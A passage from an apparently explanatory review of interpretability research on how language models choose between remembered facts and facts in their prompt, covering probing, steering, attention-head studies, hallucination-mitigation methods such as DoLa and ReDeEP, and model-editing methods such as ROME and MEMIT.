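Logs and reruns can show which source an answer came from, but neither they nor the answer's probability can show how the model produced it. In the invented Apple example, lowering the logit for Cook by 3 would have had the same effect on the probabilities as raising the logit for Ternus by 3. To tell such cases apart, researchers record the model's activations, the numbers its components compute while processing a prompt, and change some of them to see whether the answer changes.

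Activations are hard to interpret. Each component receives a mixture of everything that earlier components have added to the residual stream, and its effect may vary with that mixture. A single number in the stream usually helps to represent many unrelated things. Removing a component also changes the input to every later component, and these changes may make up for the loss or add to it. Most of this research therefore uses small open models and very simple prompts.

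### What each method can show

| Method | What researchers do | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | Train a simple classifier to predict something from the activations | The activations contain the information |
| Steering or removal | Add something to the activations, or set some of them to zero | The change can alter the answer |
| Exchange | Run two prompts that differ in one respect and copy an activation from one run into the other | The model uses that activation, at least on these prompts |

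Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, probed Llama2-7B and Gemma2-9B for signs of conflict. They gave each model passages that either agreed with its memory or contained a substituted name, then trained classifiers on the activations to identify which kind of passage it had read. The classifiers did best on activations from the middle layers. Those activations contain information that correlates with conflict, but it may only reflect the awkwardness of the altered text, and later layers may not use it.

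Steering can push activations to values that the model never produces on its own, so a changed answer doesn't show that the unmodified model chooses between answers in the same way. Exchange partly avoids this problem because each copied value comes from a real run. Hossain and colleagues used exchange in their experiment with dated and undated questions.

### Competing mechanisms

The simplest account is that one mechanism recalls the fact, another copies from the text, and the stronger one determines the answer. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) looked for both mechanisms in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 117 million weights. They used 10,000 prompts of the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", all about facts the model could recall. The model continued with the false answer 96% of the time.

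Ortu and colleagues used the logit lens, which takes the step that turns a model's final state into logits and applies it to earlier states and to the outputs of single components. In the early layers, the true answer was easiest to read at the position of "iPhone" and the false one at the position of "Google". Attention heads in later layers then moved both to the end of the prompt and influenced the outcome more than the feed-forward layers did.

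Two of the model's 144 heads supplied about 70% of the total push toward the true answer, by attending to "Google" and lowering its logit rather than raising the logit for "Apple". Much of what looks like recall in this model is therefore suppressed copying. Removing both heads cut the share of true answers from 4.1% to 0.7%. Multiplying their attention to the false answer by five instead raised the share from 4.1% to 50%. A similar change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised that model's share from 30% to 50%.

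The word "Redefine" arguably tells the model to accept the false statement, so a true answer could count as a failure to follow instructions. The heads may also be less specialized in newer models. In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) reproduced the main findings on GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B but found much less specialization in Llama 3.1 8B.

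### Memory heads and context heads

In their experiment with false capitals, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick had already found attention heads that favored either the remembered answer or the one in the prompt. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with similar prompts. In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, they named the two types memory heads and context heads and proposed that their roles are mutually exclusive.

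Researchers gave models prompts that stated a false capital for a country, then blocked attention between chosen words and the end of the prompt to trace how information moved. In their account, early feed-forward layers first add information about the words in the prompt, and attention heads then move information about the question to the final position. In the later layers, memory heads use the country's name to retrieve the true capital, while context heads copy the false capital from the text. When GPT-2 XL would otherwise have answered from memory, blocking attention to the false capital made that answer more probable, and blocking attention to the country's name beside it made it less probable.

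When the prompt contained one sentence with the true capital and another with a false one, GPT-2 XL gave the true capital 97.6% of the time, but it now copied the name from the true sentence instead of drawing it from the country's name. This could help explain why models in the experiments of Kortukov and colleagues kept a wrong answer from memory more often when that answer also appeared in the passage. However, those experiments used different models, and nobody has traced the effect in their passages.

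Jin and colleagues looked for the most influential heads by running the model with a placeholder instead of the false capital, copying one head's activation from that run into the original run, and measuring the change in the output. They then set the output of selected heads to zero. Across eight models, removing context heads raised the average share of memory answers from 49.7% to 93.7%, and removing memory heads raised the share of context answers from 50.3% to 88.8%.

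The researchers chose the heads using only questions about capitals, but removing them also worked on other topics, though often less well. In GPT-2 XL, the share of memory answers rose from 59% to 98% on capitals but only from 42% to 53% on questions about continents. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the heads may have other functions and that they did not test how removing them affects the model's general abilities.

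Some remedies discussed in later sections rely on a similar division. ParamMute and ReDeEP, for example, treat certain feed-forward layers as a source of memory that can override the context.

### Heads that change roles

In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) tested whether heads keep their roles when the form of the conflict changes. They asked the open model Gemma-2b about capitals with no conflict, with a one-sentence false claim, or with a coherent false passage. They then removed parts of the model and measured how the probability of the memory answer changed.

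Without a conflict, removing almost any layer's components lowered that probability. With the coherent passage, removing almost any of them raised it, and with the single false sentence the effects were mixed. None of the model's 26 layers raised the probability in all three conditions when removed whole. Removing only the attention part raised it in all three conditions for six layers, and removing only the feed-forward part did so for one.

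Individual heads also changed roles. These are the four that Li and colleagues ranked as the top context heads, with the change in the probability of the context answer after intervention:

| Head (layer, number) | One false sentence | Coherent false passage |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| 15, 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| 9, 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| 13, 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

The paper's description of the intervention is confusing because it attributes these changes to removing the heads, but a head whose removal makes the context answer more probable would normally be called a memory head. Whatever the heads are called, two of the four reversed their effect when the passage became coherent.

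Interventions that helped individually could also interfere with each other when combined. With coherent passages, the memory answer had a probability of 0.03. Intervening on the best component raised it to 0.12 and on the best three to 0.24, but with the best ten it fell to 0.14. Li and colleagues attribute this to the fact that each component depends on its input. Changing an early layer alters what later heads receive, so an intervention that helped by itself may no longer help.

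They call this the superposition of contextual information and parametric memory, meaning that an influential head can contribute to both sources and that its role depends on its input. (In interpretability research, "superposition" more often means that a model represents more features than it has dimensions.) They prove that, in a simplified model, such heads can exist and standard training encourages them. They propose JuICE, which runs the model twice to reduce the interference.

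Four heads in one small model can't show how common reversals are. A head's effect can also reverse without any change in what the head computes. For example, a head that always strengthens information connected with France might favor Paris when one sentence names a false capital, but favor the false capital when a whole passage links it to France. The labels "memory head" and "context head" describe a head's effect on the answer in a particular test and don't reliably describe a fixed function.

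*Understanding Parametric and Contextual Knowledge Reconciliation within Large Language Models* provides evidence of greater separation between the two sources. It used a probe that can look for any named person, place or thing, and found that distinct sets of heads move information from the two sources between tokens. Conflicting information remained present across the layers. A head's effect on the final answer can still reverse, because the probe tracks where information goes, whereas Li and colleagues measured what happens to the output. Changing a single head may therefore not steer a model reliably toward either source, as Li and colleagues' results suggest and Fouilhé and colleagues also conclude.

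### The context-sensitivity knob

Even if many heads contribute to both answers, a single direction in the residual stream might control which one the model gives. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) looked for such a direction in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*. The residual stream holds a list of numbers at each position in the text. A direction is a fixed pattern of changes to that list, and a single number measures how far the list lies along it.

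In one study, researchers wrote pairs of prompts with the same false passage and question but opposite instructions: ignore the context, or use only the context. They scored a model as correct only if it followed both instructions. After they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on such pairs, it succeeded on about 90% of new questions of the same kind.

Swapping the attention outputs of layers 12 to 16 between the two prompts was enough to switch the answer, but the answer from the context did not become probable until after layer 24. The model therefore seems to select a source before it retrieves the answer.

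Minder and colleagues then searched for a direction at layer 16. Let h be the state in the prompt they wanted to change, h′ the state in the prompt with the opposite instruction, and u a direction of length 1. They replaced h with

h + [(u · h′) − (u · h)]u

This swaps the value along u and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. They adjusted u until the swap made the model give the answer the other instruction called for.

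Finally, they deleted the instruction and set the value by hand, to 6 for context and −6 for memory. The model gave both required answers on 83% of pairs, compared with 95% when it had the written instruction. In the version without the extra training, the same direction succeeded on 73% of pairs, which was better than the written instruction. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral-7B.

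This may be where the large effect of instructions described earlier arises, at least in small models. But the exchange experiment used prompts that explicitly name a source. For prompts without such an instruction, the evidence comes from steering, which doesn't show that an ordinary conflict between a headline and memory moves the same knob. The knob also worked better when the model could copy its answer from the passage than when it had to reason from the passage.

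### Sparse features

Zhao and colleagues described the activations in more detail by using a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that rewrites each state as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each entry, called a feature, is supposed to have a single meaning and has its own direction in the residual stream. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) describes the basic form of steering, in which researchers choose one feature and add its direction to the state at a chosen strength.

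Zhao and colleagues combined many features to steer a model. They chose the features that best distinguished runs in which the model had given the context answer from runs in which it had given the memory answer. To steer toward memory, they subtracted the features associated with context answers and added those associated with memory answers. They did the reverse to steer toward context.

On passages with substituted names, steering Llama3-8B toward memory raised the share of answers it gave from memory from 27% to 48%, and steering it toward context raised the share it gave from context from 43% to 78%. In Gemma2-9B, the method used fewer than 0.05% of the features in six layers.

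Both subtracting and adding features were necessary. When Zhao and colleagues only subtracted features, the model gave neither answer, and when they only added them, it did worse than without steering. They also replaced the model's states with versions rebuilt from the edited features alone, and accuracy fell almost to zero. A small set of features can therefore steer the model's choice, but the full set leaves out information the model needs to answer at all.

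### Copying and recall

Every method that Zhao and colleagues compared was worse at changing a context answer into a memory answer than at the reverse. Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, studied this asymmetry in three small models. They put a false answer either in a sentence that links it to the subject of the question or in an unrelated sentence. For example, one sentence placed Elkhorn Ridge, which is in Antarctica, on "the continent of Dublin", and another described gardening in Dublin. They averaged the difference between the model's internal states in the two cases to get a direction between copying and recall.

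Farahani and colleagues made the models copy by changing the state by three times this difference, and the change worked at several positions in the prompt. Making the models recall took a change of 30 times the difference, which worked only at the position of the false answer and made the text much less fluent.

"Easier" refers to the size and position of the change, not the success rate. On questions from PopQA, steering toward recall produced the true answer in up to 66% of cases for Gemma2-2B, while steering toward copying produced the false one in up to 34%. But the tests began with different passages, and the text in the copying test merely mentioned the false name, which gave the model little reason to use it. Pruning in Jin and colleagues' experiments raised memory answers by 44 percentage points and context answers by 38.5, which also doesn't fit a general rule that recall is harder.

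Copying may also depend on activations that the logit lens can't detect. Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, isolated the 5% of directions in the residual stream that have the least effect on the logits, which they call the dark space. They shuffled this part of the state among the words of each prompt in four layers of Qwen3-8B. The model then favored the context answer on 22% of altered passages, down from 88%, while its accuracy on factual questions without a passage fell by no more than two points.

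As a control, they shuffled a different set of directions, chosen to do the same damage to the model's general ability to predict text. This lowered the context share only to 81% but cut factual accuracy by 14 to 17 points. The dark space therefore seems to matter particularly for using context, though the effect was much weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, where the share fell from 83% to 65%. The model also didn't switch to its memory, since the probability of the memory answer changed by almost the same amount as that of an unrelated wrong answer. Use of context can therefore weaken without recall getting stronger, and counting only context answers would not reveal the difference.

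### Does the model use what researchers can decode?

In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) used all three methods to study how the stated authority of a claim affects which source a model follows. The claims were about colors. One prompt said that "the grass is definitely purple", while another called the same claim an unverified rumor. They estimated an authority direction from similar pairs of prompts in which the claim was true, so that the direction would not simply represent conflict, and then tested it on false claims.

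Steering Qwen2.5-7B by adding four times the authority difference to the low-authority prompts raised the share of context answers from 14% to 76%. Subtracting three times the difference from the high-authority prompts lowered the share from 90% to 6%.

For the exchange, Shih and colleagues took the naturally occurring value along the direction from each high-authority prompt and put it into the matching low-authority prompt, and vice versa. They repeated this at eight layers and measured how much of the gap between the two conditions had closed:

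closure = [(L′ − L) + (H − H′)] / (H − L)

H and L are the shares of context answers with high and low authority before the exchange, and H′ and L′ are the shares after it. The exchange closed 68% of the gap in Qwen, 56% in Llama-3.1-8B and 30% in OLMo-2-7B. Exchanging values along random directions had almost no effect.

Shih and colleagues summarize these figures as the share of the authority effect that the exchange reproduces, but their formula overstates that share. It adds the effects of two swaps, so a score of 100% means that authority no longer makes a difference, and a complete reversal would score 200%. On average, a single swap reproduced only about 35% of the effect in Qwen, 28% in Llama and 15% in OLMo.

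The results also differ more between models under stricter controls, which used directions that match the normal variation in the model's activations. In Qwen, the authority direction had about seven times the effect of the strongest of these controls. In Llama, it had only 1.2 times the effect of the strongest control of one type, and in OLMo the difference was marginal. The evidence that the model uses this particular direction is therefore good for Qwen but weak for Llama and OLMo.

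The direction transferred poorly to other kinds of questions, even in Qwen. On questions about what objects are made of, the direction estimated from the color questions closed only 9% of the gap, while one estimated from the material questions closed 57%. On the color questions, the material direction closed 21% of the gap and the color direction closed 74%.

The values along the direction transferred much better. Keeping the direction estimated from the materials questions but inserting values from color prompts closed 68% of the gap. The model seems to represent high and low authority with similar values in the two tasks, but along different directions.

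A further test used questions about US states and questions about countries. A direction estimated from one set distinguished high from low authority in the other with a score of at least 0.995, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Authority itself changed the share of context answers by 45 to 49 percentage points, but exchanging values along the direction estimated from the other set changed that share by at most 3.8 points at any layer.

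This is strong evidence that successful decoding doesn't guarantee a causal effect. It is weaker evidence that the model ignores the information, because the test changed only one layer at a time. In the color experiment, swapping at one layer had a smaller effect than repeating the swap at eight, and Shih and colleagues did not try repeated swaps on the states and countries.

### A direction that generalizes

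A month later, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, reported a single direction in the model's internal state that steers it toward memory or context across many tasks. They compared the model's average state after a question alone with its average state after the same question and a contradicting passage. They then added a multiple of the difference to the model's state at one layer, with one sign to favor memory and the opposite sign to favor context.

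The direction came from a set of questions with substituted names, called NQ-Swap. These are the results when Lou and colleagues applied it to other sets in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Test set | Memory answers, before → after steering to memory | Context answers, before → after steering to context |
|---|---|---|
| ParaConflict | 15.8% → 83.9% | 81.4% → 90.8% |
| MacNoise | 46.2% → 60.0% | 27.0% → 34.1% |
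| MemoTrap | 66.7% → 75.4% | 30.0% → 53.3% |
| CounterFact | 35.7% → 38.9% | 60.0% → 60.7% |

The direction transferred, but very unevenly, and steering toward context on more complex tasks also had uneven effects. RGB is a set of questions with deliberately false retrieved passages, and it counts the false answer as correct. Llama's score on it rose from 62% to 82%. Llama gained less than five points on each of six other tests of retrieval, long conversations and instruction-following.

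The direction may partly represent the presence of any text before the question. Lou and colleagues also estimated directions from passages that agreed with the model's memory and from irrelevant ones. All three directions were similar, with cosine similarities of 0.87 to 0.90 (1 would mean identical). On ParaConflict, the direction from irrelevant passages raised the share of answers from memory to 74%, and the one from contradicting passages raised it to 86.5%. Most of the effect on this set therefore doesn't require a conflict, though conflict does increase it.

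The findings of Lou and colleagues and of Shih and colleagues seem to contradict each other, but the tests are not directly comparable:

| | Shih and colleagues | Lou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast behind the direction | High or low authority, with a true claim | No passage or a contradicting one |
| Change to the activations | Natural values from a matching prompt | A chosen multiple of the direction |
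| Layers changed | Eight, or one for states and countries | One |
| Answer | The most probable of a fixed set of words | Free text, on most tests |

Lou and colleagues chose the strength that worked best on held-out NQ-Swap questions, while an exchange can use only the values that the prompts produce. A direction could therefore steer the model on many tasks even if the model makes little use of it without intervention. The two directions may also represent different things, since a claim's authority is only one influence on source choice.

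Both studies included Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so researchers could compare the results directly by taking the values the model naturally produces along Lou and colleagues' direction and swapping them between matched prompts from several tasks. Without such a test, Lou and colleagues' result shows that a direction for controlling the model can generalize, but not that the model has one general mechanism for choosing between sources. They describe the direction as a useful control axis, not a complete mechanism.

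## Trials of hallucination mitigation

The steering experiments above were meant to explain how a model chooses between its sources. Developers use similar techniques to correct a model's mistakes, usually to reduce "hallucination". *DeCoRe* (Gema, Jin et al., 2024) distinguishes factuality hallucinations, which are false claims about the world, from faithfulness hallucinations, which misrepresent the text in the prompt. According to *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026), researchers study factuality hallucinations more often.

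A fix for one type of hallucination can cause the other. If the prompt contains the premature Apple headline in July 2026, a fix that makes the model rely more on its memory changes the answer from "John Ternus", a factuality hallucination, to "Tim Cook", a faithfulness hallucination. In October, the same fix makes the answer both false and unfaithful to the prompt.

*DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) uses a third standard, defining a hallucination as content that deviates from facts seen in training. By that definition, "Tim Cook" isn't a hallucination even in October, because Cook was chief executive in the training text.

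### DoLa

DoLa, short for "decoding by contrasting layers", changes how a model picks each token. It needs no documents and no further training. It relies on the idea that early layers mostly handle grammar and later layers add facts. One example concerns the capital of the US state of Washington. "Seattle" is a plausible city name, and its probability stays about the same from layer to layer, while the probability of the right answer, "Olympia", climbs in the later layers. DoLa rewards tokens that climb:

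1. It converts the model's state at several earlier layers into token probabilities, as the logit lens does.
2. It picks the earlier layer M whose probabilities differ most from those of the final layer N.
3. It gives each token x the score log [ q_N(x) / q_M(x) ], where q is the token's probability at that layer, and turns the scores back into probabilities.

Suppose the final layer gives Seattle 45% and Olympia 40%, and the earlier layer gave them 50% and 5%. Dividing the final probabilities by the earlier ones gives 0.9 for Seattle and 8 for Olympia, so Olympia ends up with about 90% of the probability the two share. A very unlikely token can also have a high ratio, so DoLa ignores any token with less than a tenth of the top token's final probability.

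Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions built around common misconceptions. DoLa raised the score for answers that were both true and informative by 12 to 17 percentage points in four sizes of LLaMA, an early Meta model. When asked when the Declaration of Independence was signed, the 33-billion-parameter version answered 4 July 1776 without DoLa and gave the correct date, 2 August, with it.

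DoLa's gains mostly disappear in other models. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) found in *Steering off Course* that the original multiple-choice evaluation had treated DoLa's raw scores as log-probabilities, which can favor answers of a particular length. On one measure, correcting this cut the gain for the smallest LLaMA from 23 points to 11. Of nine other models, only Pythia-6.9B improved clearly, and Qwen2-72B fell from 63% to 46%. Da Silva and colleagues also found that right and wrong answers start to gain probability at the same layer, so comparing that layer with an earlier one does little to identify the right one.

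### Inference-time intervention

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) starts from the idea that a model may encode a right answer it doesn't give. Simple classifiers trained on LLaMA-7B's activations told true answers from false ones with an accuracy about 40 percentage points higher than that of the model's generated answers. This gap probably overestimates hidden knowledge, since a classifier with two options gets about half right by guessing.

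Their method uses the same classifiers:

1. Run 5,918 question-answer pairs from TruthfulQA through the model and record the output of every attention head.
2. Train a classifier on each head's outputs and keep the 48 heads with the most accurate classifiers.
3. For each of these heads, find the direction θ that leads from its average output on false answers to its average output on true ones.
4. While the model writes an answer, replace the head's output a with a + ασθ at every token.

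Here σ is how much the head's output normally varies along θ, and α sets the strength of the intervention, which was 15 in the main tests. For Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the score for true and informative answers doubled from 32.5% to 65.1%. A higher α made the model reply "I have no comment" more often. For LLaMA-7B, putting sample questions and answers in the prompt scored 49.5%, compared with 43.5% for the intervention.

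Li and colleagues also tried the shift on general-knowledge questions, using prompts that contained no documents. The model had to prefer the true answer to a false one written by GPT-4. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions and from 89.6% to 91.1% on trivia questions.

DoLa and inference-time intervention both rely on the right answer already being in the model's weights. That assumption is often reasonable, since GPT-5 and Gemini 3 failed to recall many stored facts in experiments by Calderon and colleagues. But it fails when the model's memory is wrong or out of date. For example, no layer of Claude Fable 5 contains the news that Ternus has taken over. Chuang and colleagues also acknowledge that DoLa cannot correct misinformation learned in training.

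The effect of DoLa or inference-time intervention when the prompt contains a document is hard to predict from the method's formula. DoLa amplifies whatever the later layers add, which may include names copied from the prompt. Inference-time intervention adds the same shift to the model's activations regardless of the document's content.

### Supplying new facts in the prompt

Bi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?*, tested whether such methods make a model worse at using its context. They applied them to two versions of Llama 2, with 7 and 13 billion weights. Besides DoLa and inference-time intervention, they included:

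- **CD**, which contrasts the larger model's predictions with those of the smaller one.
- **ICD**, which contrasts the model with a copy trained to hallucinate.
- **TruthX**, which edits internal states using a separately trained network that represents truthfulness.

They measured factuality with TruthfulQA and with FActScore, which breaks a long answer into single claims and checks each one. For context-faithfulness they used MQuAKE, a set of questions that take several steps to answer. The prompt contains false "edits" and worked examples that accept such edits. One question is about the official language of the country where the spouse of WWE Velocity's creator is a citizen. In the edits, Stan Lee created the show and the official language of the US is German, so the expected answer is German.

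These are the results for the smaller model, with the MQuAKE column showing accuracy when the model reasoned step by step:

| Method | TruthfulQA | FActScore | MQuAKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6% | 63.8% | 82.5% |
| DoLa | 60.8% | 61.3% | 62.5% |
| ICD | 69.1% | 66.3% | 60.5% |
| Inference-time intervention | 54.7% | 62.4% | 65.7% |
| TruthX | 73.9% | 65.3% | 26.5% |

Every method made the model worse at following the edits. TruthX, which helped most on TruthfulQA, lowered accuracy by 56 points, or 68% of its original value. (The paper's abstract gives the largest decrease as 69.7%, which doesn't match the accuracies the paper reports.) The four methods tested on the larger model lowered its accuracy by 16 to 21 points. Accuracy still fell when Bi and colleagues used a procedure that splits each question into single steps and checks every answer against the supplied facts. The smaller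 model's accuracy dropped from 54.5% to between 22.6% and 39.4%.

They attribute the losses to overconfidence in memory. To look for evidence, they took 2,000 cases and found the first token where the context answer and the memory answer differ, such as the second word of "United States" and "United Kingdom". With the methods switched on, the average probability of the context token fell and that of the memory token rose. This shift toward memory would be less likely if the methods merely made the models erratic.

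The analysis of hidden states covers only inference-time intervention and TruthX, because the other methods don't change those states. Bi and colleagues used t-SNE to compress the states from 4,096 dimensions to two, then plotted them with and without the new facts in the prompt. Adding the facts spread the points out and moved them away from their original positions in the unmodified model, but they stayed much closer to those positions with either method. This fits the idea that the methods make a model stick to what it remembers. However, t-SNE doesn't reliably preserve distances or spread, so the plots are weak evidence.

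MQuAKE also tests more than whether a model accepts a fact it is given. In one answer that Bi and colleagues list as unfaithful, the model followed its context by accepting the false claim that the singer Chad Kroeger is married to Maureen Lipman. It then made an error of recall, giving Lipman's nationality as Canadian instead of British. Bi and colleagues also count an answer as unfaithful if it ignores the format of the worked examples.

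### Replications and counterexamples

For inference-time intervention, the evidence points to general damage as well as a shift toward memory. In the study by Bi and colleagues, it cost 17 points on MQuAKE and brought almost no gain in factuality, so the model got nothing in return for the loss. Gema and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3 8B, with these results:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
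| TruthfulQA | 55.7% | 62.8% |
| Trivia questions, no document | 56.6% | 48.4% |
| Natural Questions, original document | 69.7% | 56.2% |
| Natural Questions, substituted name | 60.6% | 51.1% |

The model became worse at recalling facts without a document. With a document, it lost more accuracy on the original text than on the altered text, which a simple preference for memory would not explain. The 70-billion-weight version followed substituted names only about a point less often, but its TruthfulQA score fell too.

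One likely reason is that the directions came from bare questions and answers. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that such directions often fail when the prompt changes, and that strong steering can degrade the generated text.

DoLa changed Llama 3's scores on TruthfulQA and on substituted names by less than one point in both sizes, whereas the smaller Llama 2 had lost 20 points on MQuAKE. The studies used different models, tests and ways of choosing tokens. Gema and colleagues' baseline always took the most probable token, while Bi and colleagues sampled at random from the likelier ones. DoLa can flatten the probabilities of tokens the model was sure of, so random sampling may have added errors.

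DeCoRe, proposed by Gema and colleagues, can make a model follow its prompt more faithfully without making it less truthful. It compares the model with a copy whose attention heads for retrieving information from the prompt are switched off, and favors tokens to which the intact model gives a higher probability. In Llama 3 70B, this raised the share of answers that followed names substituted into the prompt from 76.1% to 79.8%, and the TruthfulQA score from 70.6% to 73.4%. In the 8B model, the first figure rose by more than five points and the second barely changed. Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) likewise report in *Context-DPO* that training models to follow their context did not lower their TruthfulQA scores.

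These studies measured factuality and context-faithfulness on separate questions, where a model can improve at both. When a retrieved page is false, the model must still choose between giving the correct answer and following the page.

Bi and colleagues did not test methods that train a model to be factual, because they considered such training costly and thought it might harm the model's existing knowledge. The losses they found therefore also don't show that this training makes a model ignore documents. The newest models in any of these tests of DoLa and inference-time intervention date from 2024.

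### ReDeEP

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, address the opposite error, in which a model has the right document and still writes something the document doesn't support. They studied Llama 2 7B on RAG responses that people had labeled for unsupported claims, and computed two scores for each generated token:

- **The context score** measures how well an attention head's reading of the document matches what the model writes. It takes the tenth of the document's tokens to which the head attends most, averages their final states and compares the result with the state of the generated token.
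- **The memory score** measures how much a feed-forward layer changes the prediction. It compares the token probabilities just before the layer with those just after it.

In 1,006 of the model's 1,024 heads, the average context score was higher for supported responses than for unsupported ones. The heads most closely linked to the difference tended to be copying heads, which carry information from one token to another. In the later feed-forward layers, memory scores were higher for unsupported responses. ReDeEP combines the two:

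H(t) = α · (sum of memory scores) − β · (sum of context scores)

The sums run over the selected feed-forward layers and copying heads, and α and β are positive weights fitted to labeled data. A response's score is the average of H over its tokens, and a high score signals a hallucination. When scores are high, a companion method strengthens the copying heads and weakens the feed-forward layers.

When ReDeEP scores one unsupported and one supported response from Llama 2 7B, it scores the unsupported one higher about 75% of the time, where chance is 50%. The best rival method reached 73%. ReDeEP's lead was larger on a second dataset, at 79% against 71%.

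The formula has no term for whether the document is true. Suppose an assistant reads the Apple headline in July and answers "John Ternus". If the copying heads copy the name from the headline and the feed-forward layers add little, the score is low and the detector does not flag the false answer. The correct answer, "Tim Cook", is likely to get a high score because it comes from memory, and the companion method would then push the model toward "John Ternus". Sun and colleagues call a response "truthful" when the document supports it, which is safe only because they restrict the problem to accurate and relevant documents.

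ReDeEP treats a large contribution from the later layers as a warning sign of hallucination, while DoLa amplifies that contribution. Both can be right in their own settings, because the later layers may supply a missing fact when the model has no document, but may override the document when it has a correct one.

### Scope or defect?

One defense of these methods is that none of them was built to settle conflicts. Chuang and colleagues list the lack of retrieval among DoLa's limitations, Li and colleagues tested general knowledge without documents, and ReDeEP assumes that its documents are right. It is therefore somewhat unfair to fault DoLa for failing on MQuAKE. Many of MQuAKE's edits are also absurd, such as making German the official language of the US, and a method meant to make models truthful has arguably succeeded if the model does not repeat them.

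The reply is fair to the papers, but it doesn't help a developer who adds retrieval later. Li and colleagues show that their shift can be built permanently into a model, and they released a version of Llama 2 that includes it. Once built in, the shift applies to every prompt, including one that contains a correct and recent page.

DoLa is easier to confine, since the surrounding software could switch it off whenever it adds documents. But retrieved passages often don't settle the question, as in the DRUID dataset, and the model must then still rely on its memory. Cheng and colleagues found that even irrelevant text can suppress that memory. The presence of a document is therefore a poor signal for when to switch DoLa off.

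## Trials of model editing

Model editing deals with a conflict by changing the model's memory. Anthropic could in principle alter Claude Fable 5's weights so that it answered "Who is the CEO of Apple?" from memory with "John Ternus". Its memory would then agree with the headline it retrieves in October 2026.

A different document could bring the conflict back. If the retriever returned an old profile of Tim Cook, the edited memory would be right and the page wrong. Once Ternus leaves the job, the edit will be out of date, and a page naming the next chief executive will be correct. In both cases the edit makes the model remember Ternus but doesn't help it judge how far to trust the page.

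### Rewriting one fact

The best-known editing method is ROME ("rank-one model editing"), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They built it to study how models store facts, not as a practical way to update models.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" first looked for where GPT-2 XL recalls a fact. The experiment recorded the model's internal states on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", then repeated the prompt with random noise added to the tokens of "Space Needle". The noise cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Further runs kept the noise but restored one internal state at a time. Restoring a middle-layer state at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring the output of feed-forward layers recovered up to 6.6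 points, while restoring attention recovered only 1.6.

ROME therefore edits one feed-forward layer in the middle of the model. It treats the layer's second weight matrix, W, as a store of keys and values. The key k is a list of numbers that represents the subject, and the value Wk is what the layer adds to the residual stream in response. An edit takes three steps:

1. **Find the key.** Run the model on short random texts that end with the subject's name, and average the lists of numbers that reach W. Call the result k\*.
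2. **Find the value.** Search for an output v\* that makes the model give the new answer while hardly changing how it completes "Space Needle is a".
3. **Change the matrix.** Replace W with a matrix Ŵ that returns v\* for k\*.

The formula for the third step is:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / [(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*]

The numerator of Λ is the difference between the value the edit needs and the value W now returns for k\*. C summarizes the keys that the layer normally receives, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia text. The symbol ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. The edited matrix disturbs the existing pairs less, as measured by squared error, than any other matrix that returns v\* for k\*. The change to W is a rank-one matrix, meaning a single column multiplied by a single row.

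In an invented example, keys and values have only two numbers, and C is the identity matrix, so it drops out. Apple's key is (1, 0). W has the rows (5, 0) and (4, 1), so the value for Apple is (5, 4), where the first number counts toward Cook and the second toward Ternus. To get (5, 7) instead, ROME adds 3 to the lower-left entry of W. This doesn't change the value for a company with the key (0, 1), but a company with the key (0.6, 0.8), which partly overlaps with Apple's, gets an extra 1.8 toward Ternus. Real keys have thousands of numbers, and such overlap is one way an edit can affect other facts.

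Each edit also works in only one direction. Changing the completion of "The CEO of Apple is" doesn't change the completion of "Tim Cook is the CEO of", which needs its own edit. An edit that removes a context-memory conflict can therefore create an intra-memory one.

### Many facts, or none in the weights

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) extended the method to thousands of facts in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*. Their version, MEMIT, computes one change Δ for a whole batch:

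Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

K₁ contains the keys of all the new facts side by side, and R contains the differences between the values required for those facts and the values the layer currently returns. C₀ represents the existing keys, multiplied by a weight that sets how strongly to protect them. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, ROME requires the new value to be exact, while MEMIT accepts a least-squares compromise between new and old facts. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers (six in the open model GPT-J).

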